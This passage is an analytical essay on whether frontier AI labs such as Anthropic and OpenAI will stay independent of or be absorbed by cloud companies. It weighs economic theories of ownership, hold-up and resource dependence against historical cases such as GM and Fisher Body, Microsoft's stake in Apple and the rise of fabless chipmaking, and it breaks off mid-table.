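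The GM-Fisher case better supports the absorption view in another way, by showing that limits on a large shareholder's control can expire. GM's 60% stake in Fisher did not give it control, because for five years its shares sat in a trust that could vote only if all four trustees agreed, and Fisher's side named two. The trust expired in 1924, and within two years GM owned all of Fisher. Amazon and Google also hold large stakes in Anthropic without control, and the founders' special share in Anthropic can lapse too.

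The best objection to the hold-up premise is that the labs can spread their work across suppliers. Anthropic uses Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, which BCLP calls "managed dependence". Birch's spare software was wasteful because one cloud could supply everything Birch needed. A lab that needs more chips than any one company can deliver has to write software for several kinds of chip anyway, so protecting itself against hold-up takes almost no extra work.

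Contract renewals would show whether the theory holds. It does if a cloud company raises a lab's price well above what other customers pay, or demands voting rights in exchange for chips. SpaceX can end part of its contract with Anthropic from January 2027, but it supplies Nvidia chips that other companies also rent out, so a dispute there would be better evidence of chip scarcity than of how hard it is to leave one chip design.

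### Selling models at a loss

An integrated company can also hurt independent labs without owning a lab itself. Suppose an office software company makes a profit of $20 a month from each customer and can add an AI assistant that costs it $5 a month per customer to run. Giving the assistant away cuts its profit to $15 per customer, but this is still worthwhile if more than a quarter of its customers would otherwise leave for a rival. If it has 100 customers and 30 would leave, it makes $1,500 a month by giving the assistant away and $1,400 by not offering one. A stand-alone lab selling the same assistant must charge at least $5 a month to cover its costs, while the software company's customers get theirs free.

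The software company in this example does not plan to drive anyone out of business. Predatory pricing, which means selling below cost until rivals fail and then raising prices, would be harsher, and Brookings' *Market concentration implications of foundation models* urged regulators to guard against it. Existing customers are also hard to win away. Marciniak notes that a business that has fitted its data, security checks and staff training to one company's products may pay a lot to move.

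Part of Mallaby's argument has held up poorly. He thought that a developer would lose users to free models if it charged for its own or filled it with irritating advertisements. But ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users in December 2026, even though Google offers a strong rival for free. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 1.7 times OpenAI's, and it earns its money largely from businesses, which will pay extra for a model that writes better code.

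Integration can also hurt the company doing the subsidising. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a merger between a model developer and a firm that builds applications on its model. The merger removes the fee between them, but ties the application to the in-house model even when a rival's would be cheaper to adapt. Joint profit rises if the application firm learns a lot that is specific to that model, and can fall if it doesn't. The paper doesn't include a cloud company, but Microsoft and Amazon face a similar choice. Each could push its own models at a loss, but would then risk losing cloud customers who want Claude or GPT.

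If subsidies are going to determine whether the stand-alone labs stay independent, those labs' prices should fall towards their running costs while the integrated labs gain customers. A fall in prices alone wouldn't prove much, because chips and software get cheaper to run every year. Even if subsidised rivals shrink a lab, it will be absorbed only if someone wants to buy it.

### Buying a lab in distress

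A lab's cloud supplier may be willing to pay more for the lab than any other bidder. Suppose a lab called Birch is running out of cash and an outside bidder values it at $50 billion. Birch's supplier agrees with that valuation but also expects $20 billion of profit from the rest of Birch's compute contract, which a new owner might try to escape. The supplier can therefore bid up to $70 billion. If Birch owes the supplier $10 billion that it can't otherwise repay, the supplier can offer to cancel the debt as part of the price. If the supplier already owns shares in Birch, it gets part of the price back. Amazon is in this position with Anthropic, as a supplier, shareholder and holder of convertible notes.

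Delphi, GM's former parts division, went bankrupt in 2005 and ran a steering business solely for GM. Because GM depended on those parts, it lent Delphi roughly $450 million to keep it operating, and in 2009 it announced that it would buy the steering business, according to *GM vs. TCE* (2009), a post on the economics blog Organizations and Markets. With AI, the supplier (the cloud company) would be rescuing its customer (the lab) instead, but the incentive is the same.

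OpenAI's suppliers would lose a great deal if it failed, but a downturn severe enough to sink a lab would probably hurt them too. *OpenAI's doom loop* (Blakeley, 2026) reports that the hyperscalers have already borrowed more than $350 billion in the bond markets this year. A cloud company with idle data centres and a falling share price may not want to take on a lab's other bills. If Microsoft bought OpenAI, the $250 billion that OpenAI has promised to Azure would become a payment within one company, but OpenAI would still owe Oracle the roughly $300 billion it has promised.

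OpenAI is also far from a forced sale at a low price. It is trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from about $1.5 trillion in September. Very few companies could buy it near that price, and the OpenAI Foundation could refuse to sell. Suppliers could help it at less expense by accepting late payment or taking more shares in place of cash. A rescue would therefore count as absorption if the rescuer took board seats or voting control, but not if it took cheap non-voting shares.

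### Hiring the lab instead of buying it

A licence-and-hire deal avoids most of these obstacles. The large company pays the start-up for a licence to its technology, and the start-up can pass the fee on to its investors. The founders and most of the researchers then join the large company. The start-up still exists, with the same shareholders and perhaps a new line of business, but without the people who built its models. In March 2024 Microsoft paid Inflection AI $650 million in such a deal and hired its co-founders and most of its staff. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.AI. Competition authorities looked into these deals because they may amount to takeovers.

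Anthropic and OpenAI are less protected against a cloud company licensing their technology and hiring their staff than against a takeover. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation can stop a merger, and the labs' boards can refuse to license anything more, but they can't stop people from resigning. Microsoft already has a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, though BCLP notes that it excludes some research. Amazon has no comparable rights to Anthropic's technology.

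Money is the main obstacle to a cloud company hiring away a lab's staff. Employees who own valuable shares in a lab have little reason to give them up, so a mass departure is likely only when those shares are falling fast or when the staff have turned against the board, as at OpenAI in November 2023. The lab's contracts would also stay with the abandoned company, so a cloud company that hired away its own customer's staff could bankrupt the customer and lose the money it is owed.

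The Fisher Body case also suggests a risk for the buyer. Freeland argued that GM bought its first stake mainly to secure the Fisher brothers' skills, and that the brothers succeeded in holding GM up only after they became its employees. A cloud company that took in a lab's researchers would not own what they know, so it would be exposed to their demands instead of the lab's. This may be one reason to remain a supplier.

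A lab that lost its people this way would still count as independent under the voting test, because its shareholders and directors would not have changed. Forecasters should count it as absorbed once its leaders and most of its researchers work for a cloud company.

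## The case that the labs will stay independent

One reason to expect OpenAI and Anthropic to stay independent is that the people who control them show no wish to sell. Sam Altman told *Vanity Fair* that OpenAI's mission matters more than its share price, and that if the price drops, "then it falls" (Dina, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, 2026). He owns no shares in the company, so a generous bid wouldn't make him richer. When OpenAI announced its plan to list in June, he argued in a long post that AI should not belong to a handful of companies or governments (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). Anthropic's leaders have written their preference for independence into the company's legal structure, and Mowshowitz expects the founders to run it more or less indefinitely.

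Statements like these are easy to make while investors are eager to fund the labs. Altman was also arguing against concentrated power in general, not promising to refuse a bid, and the OpenAI Foundation would make that decision anyway. Still, because the leaders want to stay independent, a takeover would require some pressure. Four arguments, two from economic theory and two from the state of the market, suggest that this pressure will be too weak.

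### When talent is the main input

The hold-up theory explains why firms merge but not why they stop merging. Grossman and Hart (1986) tried to fill that gap in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, which defines ownership as the right to decide whatever a contract leaves out. If a publisher wants an extra print run that its contract with a printer doesn't mention, the owner of the press decides. A publisher that buys the press gains that right, but the printer loses it and then has less reason to put effort into the business.

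Suppose the researchers at Cedar, a hypothetical lab, own it. They could spend a year improving its model, but they would have to turn down other work worth $4 billion to them. The improved model would earn an extra $10 billion if the researchers and their cloud supplier worked together. If they didn't, it would earn an extra $6 billion for whichever of them owned it. Nobody can describe the improvement in a contract beforehand, so the two sides bargain afterwards and each take half of the $4 billion that working together adds.

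| Owner of the model | Researchers receive | Cloud company receives | Do the researchers make the effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | $6 billion + $2 billion | $2 billion | Yes, because $8 billion exceeds $4 billion |
| Cloud company | $2 billion | $6 billion + $2 billion | No, because $2 billion is less than $4 billion |

If the cloud company buys Cedar, the improvement never happens, so the company earns nothing from it. It would do better to stay a supplier and collect $2 billion.

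Grossman and Hart argued that an owner can't bind itself never to use powers that no contract lists. They therefore rejected the solution of having the owner promise to leave an acquired company alone and pay that company's managers according to its profit. The cloud company might honour every written term with Cedar and still, in a chip shortage, give Cedar's chips to its own office software division.

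Their evidence came from insurance. Some agents own their client lists and can take them to another insurer, while for others the insurer owns the list. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, where customers often switch and good service persuades them to renew. In life insurance, where customers rarely switch, the share was about 12%. AI customers are more like property and casualty customers. According to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a report on a September draft of the prospectus, most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract, and two of them each supplied 12% of its 2025 revenue. The lab has to win these customers again with each new model, which takes effort that no contract can specify.

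The theory also gives little weight to the cloud company's largest contribution, which is data centre capacity. A contract can specify how many megawatts a supplier must deliver and when, so the supplier doesn't need to own the lab to get paid.

This theory is hard to apply to the real labs because their researchers are already employees. A researcher who leaves Anthropic takes skills but not the model, much like an insurance agent who leaves the client list behind. A takeover would replace one set of owners with another, and would weaken the researchers only to the extent that they now have control through their shares and the founders' votes. So the theory supports control by founders and staff more than independence as such. Grossman and Hart added that people who need outside money may have to give up some control to get it. Anthropic has largely avoided this by selling its partners non-voting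 shares, but a lab with fewer willing investors might not be able to.

### Why growing industries split up

Adam Smith argued that people specialise more as markets grow. *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (Stigler, 1951) extended the idea to firms. A young industry needs materials and machines that nobody sells yet, so its firms make their own. As the industry grows, some of these tasks become large enough to support a specialist, which can do them more cheaply by serving many customers. American cotton mills, for example, first built textile machines in their own workshops, and machine-making later became a separate industry. When an industry declines, the specialists lose business and the surviving firms take the tasks back.

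On this view, a company like Google that builds its own chips, data centres and models is typical of a young industry, and specialists should gain on it as demand grows. Langlois (2003) argues in *The vanishing hand* that the giant integrated corporations of the early twentieth century were a temporary episode in a long trend towards specialisation.

Stigler had little statistical evidence. Among American manufacturers with several plants, the share whose plants supplied one another fell from 13% in 1919 to 10% in 1937, but he admitted that these firms might still have produced a larger share of total output.

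He also described conditions in which growing industries integrate anyway. During and just after the Second World War, American price controls held the prices of some goods below what buyers would have paid. Sellers rationed these goods, and buyers and sellers merged to get around the controls. Cartels and monopolies also encourage integration, because customers try to escape their prices. Elberfeld (2002), in *Market size and vertical integration*, tested Stigler's prediction in a mathematical model. It held when new suppliers could enter freely and firms competed. When entry was restricted or the suppliers colluded, integration increased as the market grew.

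AI fits neither case neatly. New suppliers such as CoreWeave and Lambda have entered the cloud business, but far fewer companies can make advanced chips, and chips are scarce enough that suppliers choose whom to serve first. Even in the cloud business, entry is hard because a new provider needs committed customers before it can build, and a lab hesitates to commit before the data centre exists. De Fontenay and Hogendorn (2005), in *Entry and Vertical Disintegration*, found that coordination failures can prevent an industry from splitting into specialist firms even when the split would be efficient, and that established firms can exploit these failures.

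Clayton Christensen, a business scholar, asked whether two companies can build two parts of a product separately. The Christensen Institute's *Modularity Theory* calls the boundary between the parts modular if both companies can specify what matters, measure it and predict how the parts will behave together. The boundary between a model and an app that calls it through an API is fairly modular, so an app developer can often switch models. The boundary between a model and the chips that train it is much less modular, because engineers tune each to the other.

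Christensen, Verlinden and Westerman (2002), in *Disruption, disintegration and the dissipation of differentiability*, concluded that integrated firms have the greatest advantage where customers want more performance than any product offers, and that specialists do better once products exceed what customers need. This is a problem for the independence view because customers at the frontier still want better models, so integrated labs should dominate there and specialists should do best in cheaper models. Every's *Disrupting Disruption Pt. 2* objects that "good enough" may never arrive for many customers, so this may not change.

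So far the prediction has not held at the frontier. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, from June 2026, put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, even though SpaceX has its own data centres and Anthropic rents them. Axios attributed the lead to an early focus on business customers but thought it could be fleeting, partly because Google was raising $80 billion for AI.

The two theories together predict a return to integration if demand for AI shrinks, if chips stay rationed or controlled by a few companies, or if customers keep wanting more than the best models can do. Demand is growing, but the other two conditions are at least partly true today. These conditions don't determine who buys whom, though. A lab could also integrate by buying a chip designer, and its shareholders would still control it.

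### The price of a lab

Buying Anthropic would cost more than five times as much as Vodafone's purchase of the German phone company Mannesmann in 2000, for many years the largest takeover on record. Anthropic was worth $965 billion when it filed confidentially for its listing, according to Fortune (2026). When it listed in November, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price. The Mannesmann deal cost between $180 billion and $200 billion, depending on how one values the shares that Vodafone paid with.

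The 85% of Anthropic that Amazon doesn't own would cost about $940 billion, or more than $1.2 trillion if Amazon paid 30% above the offer price. No company holds that much cash, so a buyer would pay mostly in its own shares. A company worth $3 trillion that issued $1.2 trillion of new shares would give Anthropic's shareholders about 29% of the combined business. The buyer's existing shareholders would have to believe the lab was worth that much dilution.

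Anthropic is also under no pressure to accept a low bid. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand in October, out of $141 billion raised, and Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026. Even with no revenue, the $131 billion would cover nearly two years of commitments at the rate due in the twelve months from September, although the yearly amount due will rise.

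A high valuation protects a lab only while it lasts. Anthropic's value would have to fall by more than four-fifths to reach the size of the Mannesmann deal, but labs become targets when investors lose faith in them. If several labs and their suppliers fell together, the buyers' shares would be worth less too, so the labs might not be much cheaper relative to the buyers. A lab is at greater risk if its own models fail while the rest of the industry prospers. A high valuation also doesn't prevent a licence-and-hire deal.

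### Competition among the clouds

A supplier has less leverage over a lab that can buy computing capacity elsewhere. In April 2026 alone, according to the investment firm InterCapital, Anthropic secured up to 5 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips and about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs through Broadcom. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes calls this spread of suppliers deliberate and thinks it gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller lab has.

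Competition between clouds can also make a lab more valuable if it stays independent. Suppose the hypothetical lab Alder sells $10 billion of its models a year through each of three rival clouds. One of them buys Alder, and the other two stop promoting its models, which now belong to a competitor. If half of their Alder customers move to the buyer's cloud and the rest switch to other models, Alder loses $10 billion of its $30 billion in annual sales. The buyer would need very large savings elsewhere to make up for that.

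Rivalry between cloud companies doesn't always help a lab stay independent. A cloud company might buy Alder at a loss to keep it away from a competitor. Other suppliers are useful only if they have spare chips, and Rolfes distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has power and permits and is running. During a shortage, a lab that quarrels with Amazon can't move to Google if Google's chips are all in use. The rivals also share interests as co-owners of the same labs.

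A lab that distrusts all its suppliers can build for itself. Stigler describes how German steel companies mostly bought their fuel until a coal cartel raised prices and imposed rigid terms. Krupp and other large users then acquired their own mines, as did the cities of Cologne and Frankfurt. A lab can similarly design its own chips and build its own data centres, and Anthropic Direct is a partial step in that direction. If the threat to build is credible, suppliers have a reason to moderate their prices even if the lab never builds anything.

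The German companies could buy working mines, but a lab that designs a chip still needs another company's factory to make it. Building data centres also takes a lot of money up front. If that money comes from investors who demand votes, the lab ends its dependence on its supplier by giving those investors some control.

### Sales and compute that run through shareholders

Sales are the part of Anthropic's relationship with its shareholders that is hardest to reconcile with independence. According to 龙's report, Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar that customers spent on Anthropic's models through their marketplaces in 2025. At the end of that year, they were also collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, up from 42% a year earlier.

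Accounting could explain some of this. Anthropic counts the full price of a marketplace sale as revenue and records the fee as a cost. OpenAI has told investors that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. But if Anthropic excluded the fees, the two clouds' share of its 2025 revenue would fall only from 47% to about 43%.

Compute is the larger problem for OpenAI. About 81% of its cost of revenue, meaning the direct cost of serving customers, went to Microsoft in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That share should fall as OpenAI's newer suppliers open their data centres.

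Anthropic presents the marketplaces as an advantage because the clouds' sales teams reach customers that it couldn't easily reach alone. Many manufacturers sell through supermarkets without belonging to them, but supermarkets don't usually also supply the manufacturer and own 28% of its shares, as Amazon and Google together do with Anthropic. In terms of the insurance example, the clouds hold part of the client list. If Anthropic left a marketplace, it would have to persuade those customers to open new accounts and approve a new supplier.

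The economist David Teece studied inventors in this position. In *Going Headless*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) retell his example of the British company EMI, which invented the CT scanner. GE and Siemens took most of the business because they had the factories, service networks and hospital sales forces. Hydari and Muzaffar treat compute as something anyone can rent, which would help the labs, but they are writing about firms that build specialised software for fields such as law and accounting and don't need gigawatts of computing capacity.

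In Teece's theory, an inventor can keep the profits without owning factories or sales networks if rivals can't copy the invention. The case for independence therefore depends on the labs' models staying hard to replace. The third quarter of 2026 was a mild test of this. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in three months, by Mowshowitz's count, even though its models had lost ground to competitors. Neither stand-alone lab has yet faced the harder test of spending a year clearly behind Google, whose cloud also sells Anthropic's models.

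## The case that the labs will be dependent without being owned

A cloud company can make a lot of money from a lab it does not control. It rents out the chips, keeps a fee on the sales it handles and gains when its shares in the lab rise. The third view holds that these arrangements will last because the cloud companies already get most of what a takeover would bring them. This view and the forecast of independence make the same prediction on the voting test. They differ on economic interest, compute and revenue, where the third view expects the labs to remain dependent on a few cloud companies.

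### What a takeover would add

Suppose a customer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon's marketplace. Amazon keeps $16, about the usual fee in 2025. Suppose also that Anthropic pays Amazon $40 for chips that cost Amazon $25 to run, and spends $24 on everything else (these three figures are invented). Anthropic makes a profit of $20, of which about $3 belongs to Amazon as a 14.6% shareholder. Amazon therefore gains $34 ($16 from the fee, $15 from the chips and $3 from its shares) out of a joint profit of $51.

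Owning all of Anthropic would bring Amazon the other $17, but it would first have to pay more than $900 billion for everyone else's shares, and rival clouds might then drop Claude. The argument is weaker for sales on Anthropic's own website, where Amazon collects no fee and its gain falls to about $20.

So far Amazon has done better from its Anthropic shares than from renting computing to the company. Amazon valued its holding at about $74 billion in April 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). By June the figure was $190.4 billion, more than Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon over ten years (Bishop, 2026, *Who’s getting Anthropic’s compute spending?*). Bishop also found that more of Anthropic's computing money is going to Google's chips and to SpaceX than to Amazon, but Amazon's shares give it part of the profit from that computing too. Amazon and Google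 can keep their gains without running Anthropic. Lichtenberg estimated that together they had invested about $51 billion and were about $260 billion ahead at the offer price.

Microsoft's licence lets it build OpenAI's models into its own products until 2032, so a takeover would give it little technology that it can't already use. A takeover would also make Microsoft responsible for a company that expects to burn $45 billion this year. As a minority shareholder, Microsoft can refuse to put in more money, but if it owned OpenAI, refusing would mean letting its own subsidiary fail.

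### A stake as an option

An option is a right to do something later without any obligation to do it. Kogut (1991), in *Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire*, argued that companies use joint ventures, businesses that two or more firms own together, as options. A firm with a part share can watch the market develop and buy out its partner if the market does well. Among the 92 manufacturing joint ventures Kogut studied, unexpected growth in a venture's market made a buyout more likely, but an unexpected fall in sales did not make the partners more likely to close the venture. This is what one would expect of an option, since its holder can act on good news and wait out bad news at little cost.

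For the same reason, a cloud company may put off a takeover that would be profitable today. Suppose it owns 15% of a lab called Elm and can buy the rest at a fair price now or in two years. The legal fight and reorganisation would cost an unrecoverable $10 billion. There is an even chance that Elm's models will still be among the best in two years. If they are, the merger would bring savings worth $30 billion, and if they aren't, it would bring none.

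| Choice | Elm stays among the best | Elm falls behind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | Gain $20 billion | Lose $10 billion | Gain $5 billion |
| Wait, and buy only if Elm does well | Gain $20 billion | $0 | Gain $10 billion |

Buying now makes money on average, but waiting makes $5 billion more because half the time it avoids wasting $10 billion. This advantage comes entirely from uncertainty about the savings. If they were certain to be $15 billion, both choices would earn $5 billion.

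The table leaves out some reasons to buy now. If merging now would also save more than $5 billion over the two years, the cloud company should buy at once. A rival might buy Elm first, which is another reason to hurry. That risk is small for the real labs, because the people who can refuse Amazon's bid for Anthropic can refuse Google's too. The labs' defences against a takeover therefore make it easier for every cloud company to wait.

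Amazon also holds a literal option. Its notes convert into Anthropic shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year of the loan, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At $5.05, $1,000 of notes becomes 198 shares, worth about $16,400 at the offer price of $83. If Anthropic had failed, Amazon would have had a lender's claim on whatever was left, ahead of the shareholders.

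But these notes convert only into non-voting shares, so they are an option on profits but not control. Kogut's firms could end up owning the whole venture, whereas Amazon has no right to buy the rest of Anthropic and would have to persuade the board and the founders like any other bidder.

*What makes and what does not make a real option?* (2009) argues that option reasoning explains the size of a firm's stake only when the uncertainty resolves by itself, outside the venture. Amazon can learn how much businesses will pay for AI by waiting, but it can't learn how good Claude would be with twice as many chips until someone supplies them. This may be why Amazon has promised its next $15 billion in steps, as Anthropic adds computing capacity, instead of holding the money back.

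### When Microsoft bought into Apple

Lichtenberg compared the non-voting stakes in Anthropic with the one Microsoft took in Apple in 1997. Apple was losing money, and Microsoft agreed to buy $150 million of its non-voting preferred shares and to keep making Office for the Mac for five years. In return, Apple made Internet Explorer the Mac's default browser, as Engadget's *What ever became of Microsoft's $150 million investment in Apple?* (2014) recounts, and the two companies licensed each other's patents. Apple also dropped a lawsuit accusing Microsoft of copying its interface for Windows, according to Mental Floss' *On This Date in 1997, Microsoft Invested in Apple*.

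Microsoft may also have wanted to deflect criticism that it was a monopolist, as the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on August 6th* suggests. Buying Apple outright would have drawn more of that criticism.

The preferred shares also gave Microsoft the option to convert them into ordinary shares at $8.25 each from August 2000. By the end of 2001 it had converted them into about 18.2 million ordinary shares, according to *The Day Microsoft Saved Apple* (2011). Ordinary shares carry votes, but Microsoft never tried to gain more control, and it had sold the whole stake by the middle of 2003. The Next Web (2020) puts the proceeds at about $550 million, which is probably too high, since that works out at $30 a share and Apple traded below that in 2002 and 2003.

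Microsoft's investment in Apple shows that a large company can take a non-voting stake in a competitor and get what it wants without a takeover, but it is a poor precedent for lasting dependence, because Microsoft sold its stake within six years and Apple went on to flourish. Microsoft also had much less power over Apple than the cloud companies have over the labs. It didn't rent Apple its factories or collect a fee when Apple sold a computer. The part of the deal that most resembles a lab's position is Microsoft's promise to keep making Office for the Mac, since many people would not have bought a computer that couldn't run it.

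### Controlling what a lab cannot do without

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out a general theory of this kind of leverage, called resource dependence theory, in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). It holds that an organisation gains influence over another by controlling something the other needs. The influence is greater when the need is more pressing, when the controller has more freedom to decide who gets the resource, and when there are fewer other sources. It also depends on how much each side needs the other, so a supplier that depends heavily on a customer has little leverage over it.

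A cloud company can influence a lab without owning shares in it. A lab can't train a model without chips, and in a shortage a cloud company has wide freedom to decide which customers wait. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers may favour other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon, for example, is now a large investor in OpenAI as well as in Anthropic. Anthropic has several suppliers, which weakens each one's influence, but few companies can supply gigawatts of capacity.

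Marketplaces give the cloud companies a second resource, access to customers. In an earlier draft of its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this could affect how they allocate computing power and how hard they promote its models, according to 龙. In the final version, Anthropic wrote more bluntly that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts of interest are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

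These passages show that Anthropic's lawyers thought the danger specific enough to describe. They don't show that a cloud company has misused its position, since companies list risks in a prospectus partly because investors can sue over what they leave out. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so there is no comparable statement from it.

Lina Khan has been making a similar criticism for years. In February 2024, as FTC chair, she was looking for evidence that Microsoft, Google and Amazon demanded cloud spending, board seats or exclusive deals in return for their investments, according to Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024). Anthropic's contracts now show that some of the investment depends on its use of the investors' computing capacity. They don't show exclusivity, since Anthropic buys from several clouds, and neither Amazon nor Google can elect a director. When Anthropic listed in November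 2026, Khan told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, as Lichtenberg reported.

Google's stake in Anthropic reduces its incentive to keep scarce chips for itself but doesn't remove it. Suppose a batch of chips would earn Google $100 million in profit, after all costs, by running its own Gemini models. If Google rented the chips to Anthropic instead, it might make $50 million on the rent, and Anthropic might make $100 million by using them. Google's 13.4% stake would entitle it to $13.4 million of Anthropic's profit, for a total of $63.4 million. Google would therefore do better by keeping the chips, even though the two companies together would earn $150 million if it rented them out. In this example, Google would prefer to rent out the chips only if it were entitled to more than half of Anthropic's profits.

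Amazon also depends on Anthropic. Lichtenberg reported that most of the $62.9 billion Amazon gained on private investments between January and September 2026 came from its Anthropic stock. Withholding chips from the lab would therefore hurt Amazon's own accounts. Before Anthropic's listing, PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, argued that if Amazon or Google pulled back, Anthropic would lose support for its sales and its share offering at the same time. Amazon would survive the loss of Anthropic, but it is much less clear that Anthropic could quickly replace Amazon.

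### Purchase or separation

Arrangements like these may not last. Kogut's own finding counts against the third view, since the joint ventures in his sample were most likely to end in a buyout when their markets grew unexpectedly fast, and few markets have grown as fast as AI. GM went from a large stake in Fisher Body to full ownership, while Microsoft sold its stake in Apple. Pfeffer and Salancik themselves expected organisations to try to escape dependence by merging with a supplier or finding others.

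OpenAI has already partly separated from Microsoft by adding Oracle and Amazon as suppliers. Anthropic has the cash to do something similar. But cash reduces dependence only if someone has chips and power to sell, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more computing capacity than it has already promised to buy.

A lab can therefore leave one cloud company and still depend on cloud companies as a group. OpenAI moved away from Microsoft to other large suppliers, one of which also became a shareholder. The third view is much more plausible as a forecast about the group than about any one lab and cloud company. It would be wrong if the labs ran most of their work in data centres they controlled, or if neoclouds and companies like SpaceX took over most of the supply. In the second case, the labs would still depend on someone, but not on the hyperscalers.

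Amazon and Google could also sell their shares while continuing to supply the labs. The labs would then be much less economically dependent on them but just as dependent on them for compute.

### Why influence is hard to prove

It is hard to tell whether a lab is giving in to its supplier or agrees with it. If Anthropic trains a model on Amazon's chips, it may have yielded to pressure or found the chips cheap. The money Amazon pays out as Anthropic adds capacity is a visible inducement, but it doesn't prove pressure, since any discount is also an inducement to buy.

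Outsiders can't settle the question from the contracts because important terms are hidden. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out large sections of the agreements attached to its filing, including chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the capacity targets tied to Amazon's. US rules allow a company to withhold such terms if it treats them as confidential and they aren't material to investors.

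The evidence can be ambiguous, as in the Trump administration's June 2026 standoff with Anthropic over the lab's models. Fortune (2026) identified Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, as the trigger. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about an Anthropic model beforehand, according to The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*. A powerful partner appears to have harmed a lab without casting a vote, but Jassy could have complained to the government even if Amazon had owned no shares in Anthropic and rented it no chips. Amazon also stood to lose money if the dispute damaged Anthropic's value, so the complaint is hard to explain as Amazon using its leverage for profit.

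Better evidence would come from a case where the interests of a lab and its supplier plainly diverged. For example, a lab might withdraw a product that competed with its supplier's, or keep a model off a rival cloud whose customers wanted it. A chip shortage would be another test. If a cloud company kept its own models running at full capacity while the lab had to turn customers away, and the lab could neither find other chips nor make the company honour its contract, that would be dependence in Pfeffer and Salancik's sense. If the lab got its contracted share, or moved its work elsewhere within weeks, the third view would be much harder to defend.

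## What happened in semiconductors and telecommunications

Whole industries are better evidence than single deals, such as General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body or Microsoft's stake in Apple, because a forecaster can find a single deal to support almost any view. In both chipmaking and American telephone service, factories and networks became very expensive, and specialists came to depend on the companies that owned them. Chip designers did well using other companies' factories, but most of the telephone companies that rented their rivals' lines failed, and suppliers bought the two biggest.

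Two industries are still a small sample, and both are well known partly because their stories were dramatic.

### Renting a chip factory

In the 1970s chip companies such as Intel and Texas Instruments normally designed their chips, made them in their own factories and sold them. Each generation of chip factory, or fab, costs far more than the one before. *From Fabless to Fabs Everywhere* (Yeung, Huang and Xing, 2023) puts the price of a state-of-the-art fab at $200 million in 1983, $3 billion in 2001 and well over $20 billion in the early 2020s.

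Engineers who had a good design but couldn't afford a chip factory, or fab, began to rent capacity in other companies' factories. Xilinx started in 1984 without a fab, and from 1985 the Japanese company Seiko Epson made its chips. Starting a chip company then cost $5 million to $10 million without a fab and $50 million to $100 million with one, according to SemiWiki, a website about the chip business. About 250 of these "fabless" firms appeared in Silicon Valley between 1985 and 1994.

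A fabless chip designer is like an AI lab, and a fab owner is like a cloud company. The resemblance was closest in the early years, when nearly every fab belonged to a company that also sold its own chips. Designers got whatever capacity the owner could spare, and sometimes had to buy from a direct competitor. Anthropic is in a similar position with Google in 2026.

### Was TSMC's promise the condition?

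Morris Chang, who had run the chip business at Texas Instruments, founded Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) on 21 February 1987 as a pure-play foundry, a company that makes other companies' chips and sells none of its own. Hutcheson (2017) describes a strict principle of never competing with a customer, which Chang thought was the only way to build a contract manufacturing business. TSMC's technology was then two generations behind that of the big integrated chipmakers, so this promise was a large part of its appeal to customers.

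The promise matters because a designer has to give the manufacturer its complete blueprint. A manufacturer that also sold chips could learn from the blueprint or serve itself first in a shortage. Yeung and colleagues think this trust matters most for the most advanced chips, which are the most expensive to design. Customers moved towards foundries that made the promise, and by 2000 the five largest pure-play foundries had 70% of the contract manufacturing market. Another Taiwanese company, UMC, sold its own chips in the 1980s but gave that up in the mid-1990s to become a foundry.

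But the promise can't have been necessary for designers to exist, since Xilinx was in business before TSMC and many of the 250 Silicon Valley start-ups relied on integrated companies' spare capacity. It isn't necessary for winning customers either. Samsung sells its own chips and still raised its share of the foundry market from 2.4% in 2010 to 17% in 2020.

The promise probably did more to help designers become large. TSMC made well over 85% of the most advanced chips in 2022, so nearly every designer of those chips used a supplier that did not compete with it. By then TSMC also had the best technology, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of its neutrality from that of its engineering.

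*From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, from ICLE, a think tank that generally defends large firms against antitrust action, emphasises that standard design software and process design kits also helped. The kits specify exactly what a factory can make, so an outside engineer can design for it without knowing its secrets. They made the boundary between design and manufacturing more modular, in Christensen's sense.

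Investors also preferred chip designers, which needed less money and paid it back sooner. Between 2013 and 2022, Intel's shares traded at roughly one to three times book value, while Nvidia's and Qualcomm's traded at far higher multiples. In AI, investors have been willing to finance both the labs and the data centres.

### How many companies can still make the best chips

The industry names each generation of manufacturing by a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. The number no longer measures any particular part of the chip. The first five counts below come from the *Technology Node* page on WikiChip, a volunteer-edited site, and the last comes from *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* (Wong and Plummer, 2023).

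| Generation | Approximate start | Companies able to make it |
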